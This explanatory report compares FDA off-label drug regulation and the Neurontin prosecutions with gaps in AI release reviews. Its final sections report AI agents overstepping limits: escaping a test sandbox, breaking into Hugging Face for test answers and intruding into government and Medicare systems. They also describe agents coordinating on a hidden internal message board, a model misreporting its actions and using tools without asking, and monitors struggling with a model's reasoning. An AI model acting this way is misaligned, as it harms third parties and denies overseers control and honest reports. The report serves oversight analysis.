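A company that wants to sell a drug for a use the FDA hasn't reviewed can first win approval for a different use. Once a drug is on the American market, doctors can prescribe it for any condition, at any dose and to any kind of patient, and the FDA has no veto over their choice. This is called off-label use, after the label, the official document that lists a drug's approved uses.

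### How one approval opens other uses

A company applying to the FDA must name a drug's intended uses and supply evidence for them. The agency reviews the drug for those uses, and the company may then advertise it only for them. But as *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* explains, once a drug is approved for one use, doctors may prescribe it for others on their own clinical judgment. The FDA can therefore veto a drug's entry to the market and the company's claims about it, but not a doctor's decision to prescribe it for an unapproved use.

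A doctor who prescribes off-label is using an exemption as intended, though a sales representative who promotes an unapproved use to doctors usually breaks a rule. A company engages in regulatory arbitrage when it chooses which use to seek approval for with the exemption in mind. Suppose a drug might help 200,000 people with one type of epilepsy and 20 million people with chronic pain, and the epilepsy trial is cheaper and more likely to succeed. If the company applies only for epilepsy and most prescriptions then go to people with chronic pain, it is selling a pain drug that the FDA never reviewed for pain.

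### How common it is and what harm it does

*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley et al., 2006) used a national survey of what American doctors prescribed in 2001 and for which diagnoses. It estimated that 21 per cent of the use of 160 common drugs was off-label, and that 73 per cent of this off-label use had little or no scientific support. On those figures, about 15 per cent of all use of these drugs was both unapproved and poorly supported.

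Newer estimates depend heavily on the definition of off-label. Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, examined 1.6 million American prescriptions from 2016 to 2021. They found that 25 per cent were off-label if the patient only needed to have some condition the drug was approved for, and about 44 per cent if that condition had to be the one linked to the prescription. If a woman with epilepsy takes an epilepsy drug for her back pain, only the second method counts the prescription as off-label. The first method therefore misses some off-label prescriptions, while the second relies on households to report their illnesses accurately.

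The best evidence of harm comes from Quebec, where an electronic record system prompted doctors to enter the reason for each prescription. Eguale and colleagues (*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, 2016) followed 46,021 adults who started 151,305 prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. They compared the rates of adverse events (harm from a drug) for off-label and on-label use, adjusting for differences between patients.

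| Type of use | Adverse events per 10,000 person-months | Risk relative to on-label use, adjusted |
|---|---:|---:|
| On-label | 12.5 | 1.00 |
| All off-label | 19.7 | 1.44 |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 |
| Off-label with strong evidence | not given | 1.10 |

If 10,000 people took a drug for a month, there would be about seven more adverse events with off-label use than with on-label use. Almost all the extra risk came from uses without strong evidence. For well-supported uses, the adverse event rate was 1.10 times the on-label rate. That difference was not statistically significant, though the confidence interval (0.88 to 1.38) also allows for a moderate increase. Patients were not randomly assigned to treatments, and doctors may turn to off-label drugs for people who are already harder to treat, but that wouldn't easily explain why the risk was concentrated where the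 evidence was weak.

Individual drugs can do much worse than the average. Doctors have prescribed the antipsychotic olanzapine off-label to elderly people with dementia, and it raises their death rate, according to *The effect of federal and state off-label marketing investigations on drug prescribing*.

An approved use isn't necessarily safe either. Blankart and Lichtenberg found that 56 per cent of on-label prescriptions went to patients who had another condition for which the label warned against using the drug, compared with 49 per cent of off-label prescriptions.

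### The case for leaving doctors free

A cancer specialist might read a good trial of a breast cancer drug in patients with a rare tumour. If she had to wait for the FDA to approve that use, she might wait forever, because only a company with something to gain would apply. If the tumour has only 500 new patients a year, sales may never cover the cost of an application. Once a drug's patent has expired, a manufacturer that pays for a new trial shares the benefit with every competitor that makes a copy.

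Off-label use is therefore common where trials are hardest to run or least profitable. Estimates for cancer range from 30 per cent of prescribing to as much as 75 per cent of therapies. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites the higher figure and a large study in which 62 per cent of children's outpatient visits led to an off-label prescription. Companies have often tested drugs only on adults, so a children's doctor who refused to prescribe off-label would have few drugs left. People with rare diseases would also have few treatments without off-label prescribing.

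A ban on off-label prescribing would hurt many patients, including some whose treatment is backed by excellent evidence. But doctors may also prescribe drugs off-label for uses with no evidence at all, and the FDA doesn't separate these from the well-supported uses. Doctors have to do that themselves, partly with information from companies that profit from the prescriptions.

### Neurontin

In December 1993 the FDA approved gabapentin, which Warner-Lambert's Parke-Davis division sold as Neurontin, for adults with epilepsy who were already taking another drug. According to the Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million* (2004), the company also promoted it for unapproved uses including bipolar disorder, pain, migraine, attention deficit disorder and restless legs. It also promoted Neurontin as a sole treatment for epilepsy, which the FDA had specifically rejected. For bipolar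 disorder, one study had found that a placebo worked as well or better.

Warner-Lambert's representatives raised unapproved uses with doctors who hadn't asked, and its "medical liaisons" posed as scientific experts. The company also disguised promotion as consulting and education. It paid doctors as "consultants" to attend dinners and weekends in Florida, in Hawaii and at the Atlanta Olympics, where they heard presentations on off-label uses and did little or no consulting. It helped choose the speakers and topics for supposedly independent medical courses. When one speaker planned to say something unfavourable, the company planted people in the audience to ask about the drug's benefits. It also paid doctors to let representatives sit in on appointments and recommend treatment.

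According to an expert report from later litigation over gabapentin, cited in *Reporting bias in medical research*, the number of Americans taking the drug rose from about 430,000 in 1996 to nearly 6 million in 2001, and the off-label share of its use rose from 17 to 93.5 per cent. If those shares apply to patients, the number taking it off-label rose from about 70,000 to 5.6 million, while the number taking it for epilepsy rose only from roughly 360,000 to 390,000. Radley and colleagues put the off-label share in 2001 lower, at 83 per cent, still the highest of any drug they studied.

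Warner-Lambert could have asked the FDA to review the new uses, but the Department of Justice reported that the company decided against this for a commercial reason. Neurontin's patent was due to expire soon, and cheap generic copies could then compete for any use the FDA had approved. The company hoped to win approval for a successor, a "son of Neurontin", for both epilepsy and other conditions, and didn't want it to compete with generic Neurontin approved for the same uses. Meanwhile, it could sell Neurontin for pain without FDA approval for that use.

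### Whether prosecution worked

In August 1996 David Franklin, a former medical liaison at Warner-Lambert, filed a fraud suit under seal. A judge unsealed it in January 2000, and the case ended in May 2004, nearly eight years after it began. The company pleaded guilty and paid $430 million, made up of a $240 million criminal fine and $190 million to settle civil claims. The Arizona Attorney General (2004) announced that $28 million of this would fund a programme to correct what prescribers had heard.

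In *False Claims Act Prosecution Did Not Deter Off-Label Drug Use*, Kesselheim, Darby and colleagues (2011) tested whether each of these events affected prescribing. They used insurance records for low-income people over 65 in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, with 58,817 new gabapentin prescriptions between 1994 and 2005. For each condition, they fitted a trend line that could bend when Franklin filed his suit, when the judge unsealed it and when the company settled. If an event had deterred off-label use, the off-label line should have bent downwards without a similar bend in the epilepsy line.

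Off-label use grew faster after the suit began. It kept growing at about the same rate after the suit became public, and by 2004 about five times as many patients were starting gabapentin for nerve pain or psychiatric conditions as for epilepsy. The trend reversed only after the settlement. Spending on new psychiatric prescriptions had been rising by $1,835 per 10,000 people each quarter, and it began to fall by $1,181. But epilepsy prescriptions fell too, so the publicity may have made doctors less willing to prescribe the drug for any use. The steepest drop was in psychiatric use, which had the least evidence behind it. The researchers took this as "weak evidence" that the settlement had deterred off-label use, and found no evidence that the earlier stages of the suit had done so.

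Even the late decline has other possible explanations. In December 2004 the FDA approved pregabalin (Lyrica), sold by the company that by then owned Neurontin, for nerve pain caused by diabetes. It had approved a competitor's drug for the same condition a few months earlier. Some doctors may have preferred a drug approved for the condition they were treating, although Lyrica didn't go on sale until September 2005.

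The growth before 2004 is more revealing. Pfizer bought Warner-Lambert in June 2000, and the charged conduct took place before the purchase. If illegal promotion stopped then, new off-label prescriptions kept rising for nearly four years without it. Doctors had formed a habit, and articles the company had funded were still in the medical journals. Kesselheim and colleagues also consider the possibility that promotion may have continued without anyone being charged. They point to another study in which gabapentin prescriptions for bipolar disorder in Florida didn't fall when promotion stopped, but did fall when the insurer began requiring doctors to get its permission before it would pay.

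Gabapentin also remained widely prescribed after its scandal. *Non-Prescribed Gabapentinoid Use* reports that combined American prescribing of gabapentin and pregabalin tripled between 2002 and 2015, partly because doctors were looking for alternatives to opioids. Gabapentin was the seventh most prescribed drug in the country in 2019, according to *Gabapentin and pregabalin exposures reported to United States poison centers, 2012–2022*.

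### Settlements and sales

Kesselheim and colleagues put Neurontin's off-label sales at about $2 billion in 2004, so the whole settlement equalled about eleven weeks of those sales. Illegal marketing produced only some of them, but if it produced even a quarter, and half of that revenue was profit, the company made $250 million from it that year. By the test in this report's opening section, illegal promotion would have been profitable even if punishment had been certain. The penalty also came late, and Pfizer's shareholders, rather than the managers who had planned the campaign, bore its cost.

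Later settlements were much larger, but so were the sales.

| Company and year | Main drugs | Payment | Sales for comparison |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Warner-Lambert, 2004 | Neurontin | $430 million | about $2 billion off-label in 2004 |
| Eli Lilly, 2009 | Zyprexa | $1.42 billion | about the same in one quarter |
| Pfizer, 2009 | Bextra, Geodon, Zyvox, Lyrica | $2.3 billion | about $2.6 billion from Lyrica alone in 2008 |
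| GlaxoSmithKline, 2012 | Paxil, Wellbutrin, Avandia | $3 billion | about $28 billion in the years covered |

The Zyprexa comparison comes from Fierce Pharma's *Study: Bigger fines needed to ward off marketing misbehavior*. The GlaxoSmithKline sales figure comes from data The New York Times published when the company settled. These are total sales, most of which may have been lawful. The settlements also covered other misconduct, such as paying kickbacks to doctors. The Washington Times (2012) reports that GlaxoSmithKline promoted antidepressants for children and for treating obesity, and failed to give the FDA clinical data about Avandia, a diabetes drug.

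Pfizer's case is the clearest failure of deterrence. In *Justice Department Announces Largest Health Care Fraud Settlement in Its History*, the acting prosecutor in Massachusetts said that Pfizer had been breaking the same laws in its other operations while it was in his office settling the Neurontin case. Pfizer had promoted the painkiller Bextra for uses and doses that the FDA had refused to approve because of safety concerns. The settlement also covered Lyrica, Neurontin's successor.

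A drug company convicted of health care fraud can lose the right to sell to Medicare and Medicaid, the large public insurance programmes. This would hurt the company much more than a fine, but it would also cut patients off from its medicines, so prosecutors are reluctant to let it happen to a large manufacturer. In the Bextra case, a Pfizer subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn Company Inc., pleaded guilty and lost its access to the public programmes, while Pfizer's main business kept its own. CNN reported in 2010 that the subsidiary had never sold a pill.

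Some settlements tried to change the incentives inside a company. BioCentury's *GlaxoSmithKline endocrine/metabolic, neurology news* reports that GlaxoSmithKline had to change how it paid sales staff whose compensation depended on territory sales goals. A representative who earns more for every extra prescription has a reason to mention unapproved uses, even if the compliance manual forbids it.

### Paying people to report fraud

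Franklin sued under the False Claims Act, a Civil War law that punishes people who cheat the federal government. Off-label promotion isn't itself a false claim, but the argument is that the company causes one when it persuades a doctor to prescribe the drug for a use Medicaid doesn't cover. The pharmacy then bills Medicaid, and the government pays a bill it didn't owe. The company can be liable for up to three times the loss.

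Since 1986 the law has given private citizens a strong financial incentive to sue on the government's behalf. A whistleblower files the suit under seal while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If the case succeeds, the whistleblower normally gets 15 to 25 per cent of the recovery, or up to 30 per cent if the government declines to take over. Franklin received about $24.6 million. Six whistleblowers in Pfizer's 2009 case shared more than $102 million, about 15 per cent of the federal share of the civil settlement.

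Insiders know things that prescription records don't show an outside reviewer, such as what a sales representative said over dinner. Kesselheim, Mello and Studdert (2011), in *Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals*, found that 35 of 41 sets of allegations described promotion for diseases the FDA hadn't approved the drug for. In about half of those, the company had allegedly moved to a different disease with similar symptoms. For instance, the FDA had approved modafinil for sleepiness caused by narcolepsy, but the company allegedly promoted it for sleepiness in people without narcolepsy. One whistleblower said her managers wanted higher sales so they could sell the company.

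The best-known evidence that rewards work is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), which examined who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often offers a reward, and 14 per cent in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Employees have good reason to want compensation, since in 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower was fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities.

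Whistleblower rewards did not speed up the Neurontin case. Franklin came forward within about two and a half years of the drug's launch, and the government then took almost eight years to finish the case. Kesselheim and colleagues blame such delays on the complexity of the cases and a shortage of investigators. They suggest more funding, larger penalties and prison for guilty executives.

### Rewarding and requiring studies in children

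Warner-Lambert avoided new reviews because they would have cost it money. In 1997, Congress gave companies a financial incentive to study their drugs in children. A company that carries out the paediatric studies the FDA requests can get six more months without generic competition. The extension also covers adult sales of the drug, and the company earns it whether or not the drug works in children. For a drug that sells $1 billion a year, the extension protects about $500 million of sales from generic competition.

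The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 generally requires a company that applies for approval of a new drug, or of a new use or dose of an old one, to study it in children too, unless the FDA waives or postpones the requirement. Together, the reward and this requirement had produced about a thousand changes to drug labels by the early 2020s. Some added an approved use for children, while others corrected a dose or warned that the drug hadn't worked, which is just as useful to a doctor who had been prescribing without that information.

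*Economic return of clinical trials performed under the pediatric exclusivity program* (Li et al., 2007) examined nine drugs. The studies typically cost about $12 million, and the median net return to the company was $134 million, though at least one company lost money. Patients and insurers pay for this reward through six more months of high prices. It is largest for drugs that sell well to adults, which aren't necessarily the ones children need most, and it's worthless for a drug that already has generic competitors.

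The duty applies only when the company itself applies for approval. A company that sells a drug for pain without seeking approval for that use, as Warner-Lambert did, therefore doesn't have to study the drug for pain in children. The reward covers more uses, because the FDA can ask for studies of uses that aren't on the label, but the company can decline the request.

### Controlling who gets the drug

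Another approach is to restrict the supply and leave the choice of use to the doctor. In July 1998, the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, more than three decades after keeping it off the market. The manufacturer, Celgene, could supply it only to registered patients, through registered doctors and pharmacies. Women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests and use contraception, and no patient could get more than four weeks' supply at a time.

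Most of the patients taking thalidomide had cancer, for which the drug had no approval until 2006. They still had to go through the same registration and tests, because the controls covered every capsule, whatever the doctor prescribed it for. The controls did not include a check on whether the drug suited the patient's disease, however, and in 2017 Celgene paid $280 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle a whistleblower's claims that it had promoted thalidomide and a related drug for unapproved cancers.

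Isotretinoin, an acne drug that also causes severe birth defects, provides a better measure of compliance because far more young women take it. Doctors used to put a sticker on the prescription to confirm that they had followed the rules. In 2006 the FDA replaced this looser scheme with a central registry called iPLEDGE. The pharmacist must check the registry before dispensing the drug, and the registry withholds authorisation if a required pregnancy test is missing.

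*The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure in an integrated health care system* (Shin et al., 2011) compared pregnancies among women taking the drug under the two schemes. The rate fell from 3.1 to 2.7 per 1,000 courses of treatment, a disappointing improvement that could be due to chance. National reports to the FDA look more encouraging, falling from a peak of 768 pregnancies in 2006 to between 218 and 310 a year from 2011 onward. But reporting is incomplete, and the 2006 peak may partly reflect the registry's arrival, which gave doctors a new reason to report.

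A registry can require pharmacists to check that a woman has taken a pregnancy test before they dispense a drug, but it has much less influence over whether she uses contraception at home, which pharmacists cannot check. Anyone who clears an AI model for one stated use has similar difficulty controlling what the customer does with it.

### What companies may say now

The rules on promotion have become harder to enforce since the large settlements. Alfred Caronia, a sales representative for a small drug company, promoted a narcolepsy drug for unapproved uses to a doctor who was secretly recording him for the government. In December 2012 a federal appeals court in New York overturned his conviction, holding that the law against misbranding, which prosecutors used in off-label cases, couldn't prohibit truthful promotion of off-label uses.

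A strong argument for the decision is that if a doctor may lawfully prescribe a drug for migraine, it seems odd to forbid the company that knows most about the drug to tell her the truth about it. But allowing off-label promotion gives a company less reason to pay for trials, much as early sales do under Montana's law. Truthful statements can also mislead by leaving out evidence. Companies don't have to publish all their findings, and a representative could accurately describe one of the three published trials of gabapentin for bipolar disorder without mentioning that the other two were negative.

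*Caronia* protects only speech that is truthful and not misleading, so someone still has to decide whether a given statement qualifies. In a 2016 case against the device maker Vascular Solutions and its chief executive, the judge told the jury that giving doctors wholly truthful, non-misleading information about an unapproved use was not a crime. The jury acquitted both defendants (Skadden, *Recent Settlements Suggest Off-Label Cases*, 2017).

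Civil cases were less affected at first. The Food and Drug Law Institute noted that the ruling had left False Claims Act settlements almost untouched, which it thought inconsistent and unlikely to last. RPM Report's *Risperdal Settlement Shows False Claims Act Prosecutions Still Have Teeth After Caronia* describes a $2.2 billion settlement over another antipsychotic. By 2024, the Drug and Device Law Blog, written by lawyers who defend manufacturers, remarked that it hadn't discussed an off-label suit of this kind for some time. The blog has also covered a decision by a different federal appeals court, in Boston, that upheld criminal convictions for off-label promotion. Prosecutors can still use a company's statements as evidence that it intended to sell a product for a use the FDA hadn't cleared.

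In January 2025 the FDA issued final guidance on what companies may tell doctors about unapproved uses. A company can share scientifically sound material, such as a journal article or a clinical guideline, if it states clearly that the FDA hasn't approved the use and includes the information a doctor needs to judge the evidence. It should keep this material separate from its advertising and avoid sales techniques such as celebrity endorsements. The FDA says it doesn't intend to treat a communication that follows these recommendations as evidence of a new intended use.

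Under the guidance, a company in 2026 can send a doctor a sound study of its epilepsy drug as a migraine treatment, with the right disclosures. If a representative uses the same study in a sales pitch, the company takes a legal risk, though a smaller one in New York than in Boston. If the company misstates the results, *Caronia* won't protect it. The guidance doesn't bind the courts or the Justice Department, and the FDA can change it without going to Congress.

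## Where AI release reviews have shown similar gaps

Researchers could study banks and drug companies through trading data, prescription records and years of court files. There is much less evidence on AI release reviews. Most of it comes from court testimony, company announcements and press reports, and the developers ran many of the tests themselves. This evidence includes several cases of AI models in use outside a release review, but rarely the reasons they were used that way.

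### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and its partner Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested the unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the test in a New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the investigation found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that the users didn't know they were using GPT-4.

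Al-Sibai, in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, credits the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus with pointing out signs, public for some time, that Microsoft was testing its Bing chatbot in India at the end of 2022, months before the Western launch. These signs support the claim that a test took place, but they don't show whether the safety board had approved it.

More evidence came out in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in California. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that GPT-4 had reached users in India before the board reviewed it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment among the warning signs that led OpenAI's nonprofit board to briefly fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in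 her "speculative opinion", OpenAI handles safety better than Musk's AI company, but this doesn't contradict her testimony about India.

Windows Central mentions the India test in an article about Altman's dismissal and reports that OpenAI's lead counsel denied the allegations. The article covers several complaints about Altman, so the denial may not be about the test in particular.

If the reports are right, the joint board had a veto it could not enforce. Microsoft had the model and a search engine to put it in, so the board could stop the test only if Microsoft waited for its decision. The closest financial precedent is the swap that an American bank booked through its London affiliate, because in both cases a different company carried out the activity in another country. But the unguaranteed London affiliates were outside most of the American rules, whereas the joint board was supposed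 to review Microsoft's releases as well as OpenAI's.

None of these accounts establishes Microsoft's motive. Microsoft may have believed that a limited test in one country didn't count as a release, in which case the two companies disagreed about what triggers a review. Or it may have understood the rule and gone ahead anyway.

### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. If true, this would be deliberate avoidance, but the claim is weaker as evidence because Molo made it while arguing Musk's side in court.

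The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Molo asked David Schizer, an expert witness on how nonprofits are run, to assume the claim was true, as one of several assumed facts. Schizer replied that a board can't accept such conduct. His job was to say what the facts would mean if Molo proved them, so his answer is an opinion about a nonprofit board's duties and isn't evidence of what Altman did.

Tasha McCauley, who was on OpenAI's board when it fired Altman, gave more direct evidence in a video deposition. She said Altman had once told the board that three variants of ChatGPT had gone through the safety board, when only one had. Courthouse News reports that "smaller interactions" had made her doubt whether she could trust him. McCauley could speak directly about what Altman told her, but a dated list of the models submitted to the safety board would better show what it had reviewed.

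Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he had at times been deceptive with her. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* describes this as a general complaint about his management. Her testimony makes McCauley's account slightly more believable, but it doesn't settle whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review.

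The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that Musk planned to appeal. The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose by becoming a for-profit business, so the verdict neither confirms nor refutes the claims about the safety board.

When a company updates an approved model, someone has to decide whether the new version is different enough to need another review. Molo claims that people accepted an assurance that a rule didn't apply to GPT-4 Turbo, much as foreign swap dealers could accept a written statement that a trade carried no American guarantee. But the alleged assurance about GPT-4 Turbo came from the head of the company that wanted to release it, whereas the dealers relied on another company's word.

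### Cyber models for selected users

Under a restricted release, a developer gives a model to selected outside users but not to the public. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic used this approach for models that are good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Such models can help security teams repair their systems, but they can also help criminals break into them.

Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, while OpenAI planned to admit many more users. When it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, OpenAI planned to open its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, provided they passed verification checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for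 Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber.

In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for their work. Daybreak Red offers models OpenAI trained specifically for security research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber.

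Daybreak's Blue and Red access levels differ greatly in what a user can do. OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login or combining several weaknesses into one attack. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*, the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of the requests with its ordinary safeguards and 2 per cent through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which Red users can access, completed 95 per cent. The decision about who gets Red access therefore matters far more than the decision about Blue.

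OpenAI limits both levels to people and organisations doing authorised security work. They must verify their identity, secure their accounts, accept monitoring and limits on use, and make legal statements about what they are doing. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* (2026) reports that from September, individual users also needed a hardware security key, a small device that makes a stolen password much less useful.

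According to the same article, OpenAI would later publish a fuller system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Selected customers could therefore start using the model before outsiders could read the full evaluation. However, OpenAI had already assessed the model and rated its cyber abilities High, which is below Critical, the top level in its Preparedness Framework.

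GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI slowed the release to do more safety testing and let only a small group of trusted testers use the most powerful cyber functions, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Other customers got a version for defensive work. OpenAI says in Astra's system card that it can also make the model refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

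On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, and at first gave access to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, citing The Verge, reports that OpenAI planned to give all Red customers access in the following weeks. OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, but this figure covers the whole programme, so the initial group of GPT-6 Cyber users was probably much smaller.

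The table compares Daybreak with expanded access to unapproved drugs.

| Condition | Expanded access to a drug | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Patients with a serious illness and no satisfactory alternative | Approved people and organisations doing authorised security work |
| Who must agree | The doctor, the company, the FDA and an ethics reviewer | OpenAI |
| Number of users | From one patient to a large programme, with more evidence required as numbers grow | "Thousands" in Daybreak, a limited number for GPT-6 Cyber at first |
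| Monitoring | The company reports serious unexpected reactions to the FDA | OpenAI monitors users and the model |
| Effect on the main review | Must not interfere with trials | No similar condition reported |
| Expiry | Large programmes usually run until trials finish or the FDA decides | No end date reported |

Eligibility for expanded access depends on a patient's need, while eligibility for Daybreak depends mainly on whether OpenAI trusts the user. This makes sense because different people bear most of the risk. A patient who takes an unapproved drug has agreed to the risk, but a hospital whose records a hacker steals has not. This is the most important difference between the two, and it means an AI developer can't rely on the user's consent as a safeguard.

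The Daybreak conditions are stricter than expanded access in one respect, because OpenAI can monitor how its product is used. For GPT-6 Cyber, it added identity and account checks, and the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). A drug company cannot monitor a pill's use as closely once a patient takes it home. But expanded access requires the company to report problems to the FDA, whereas under Daybreak, OpenAI develops and supplies the model and decides who may join.

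OpenAI has also tried to make the model itself stay within the limits that researchers set. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber avoided attacking services outside the permitted scope in 99.93 per cent of tests, compared with 94.49 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. That is about seven violations per 10,000 tests instead of about 550. These are OpenAI's own figures, and The Insider reports that the company still worries that a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

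At least one outside company, Dragos, which specialises in securing industrial equipment, tested the Daybreak Red models in a mock power plant. GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown weaknesses in software that engineers use to manage protective equipment, and OpenAI says it refined its safeguards afterwards.

OpenAI's partner programme extends the benefits beyond approved users by letting firms such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike use the cyber models in products and services for their own customers. A customer who receives a list of security flaws isn't using the model directly, so this isn't necessarily a gap. It would be one if a partner's product let customers send the model any request they liked.

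Some security researchers think the restrictions are already too tight. They told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download other models and remove their safeguards. The FDA faced a similar problem when it considered that severe restrictions on thalidomide might push patients towards sharing pills.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber before giving anyone outside the company access, and the restrictions were part of its response to the rating, so none of this shows that it used a restricted release to avoid its own review. A gap could open later if OpenAI judged the model safe for a small group and then kept adding users without checking whether the original reasoning still applied.

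### Models at work before release

A hold on release doesn't stop a developer from running a model on its own computers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released. It had made them less likely to refuse cyber tasks, because testers learn little about how dangerous a model could be if it refuses every request. The models found weaknesses in the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to the test.

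OpenAI took days to discover the intrusion, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. OpenAI employees later said that the agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had created a message board inside the company's network and used it to work together without any human knowing.

The sandbox failed in July during a test, not an internal deployment. Under the stages OpenAI described in November, an accident like this could happen before the first safety review was due, while the model was still supposed to be confined to a sandbox.

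In August OpenAI paused activities related to Astra, including work inside the company, because it couldn't rule out that the model could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets. Astra didn't become available to customers until weeks later. The pause shows that a developer can choose to stop internal work as well as a release.

Further incidents came to light in September. OpenAI told The New York Times that its agents had targeted websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists several others, including an intrusion into Australia's Medicare system and more than 50 cases in which agents posted ChatGPT users' images on photo-sharing sites. Australia's prime minister criticised OpenAI for being slow to report the Medicare intrusion, which happened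 in June.

On 20 September another agent got onto the internet without permission. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance* reports that monitoring caught the agent quickly, but it still ran for about two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped the affected training run and paused similar work on its most capable models. According to The Insider, it resumed training in October with stronger protections and no internet access for the models.

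In its public response, OpenAI acknowledged that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went further and asked a state court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. Such an order would put an outside check on training, which release reviews do not cover.

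In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks in Codex, its coding tool, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that Astra is safer to use internally, but only if the monitor would still notice bad behaviour. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor under some adversarial conditions. OpenAI says in its safety overview for Astra that it needs ways to check alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning.

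The closest medical precedent is thalidomide, which reached American patients as an investigational drug while the FDA was blocking its sale. Thalidomide could harm only people who took it and their unborn children, but OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of organisations that had not agreed to be part of any test. Keeping a model from customers therefore did not protect those organisations.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its relatives

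On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had intended to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex in October.

In internal tests, the model was better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits set by users. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it used outside tools without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between safety and other goals. An agent has to push through some obstacles to be useful, but one that pushes through all of them will eventually do something its user didn't authorise.

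OpenAI's announcement concerned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra specifically. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports Jain as saying that OpenAI keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. That statement doesn't specify what standard the model would have to meet for use inside the company.

The hold also didn't cover the base model, the general model that a developer trains further to make a finished product. Engadget reports that OpenAI will use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6. The company planned to look for the root cause of the bad behaviour and then use reinforcement learning to reward better behaviour. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* also says OpenAI would keep refining the underlying model.

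This plan could be sensible. If the later training caused the problem, OpenAI can repeat that stage and keep the base model. If the cause lies in the base model, the problem could return in later models built on it. OpenAI was still planning its investigation when it announced the hold, so the useful safeguard is to test each finished model again.

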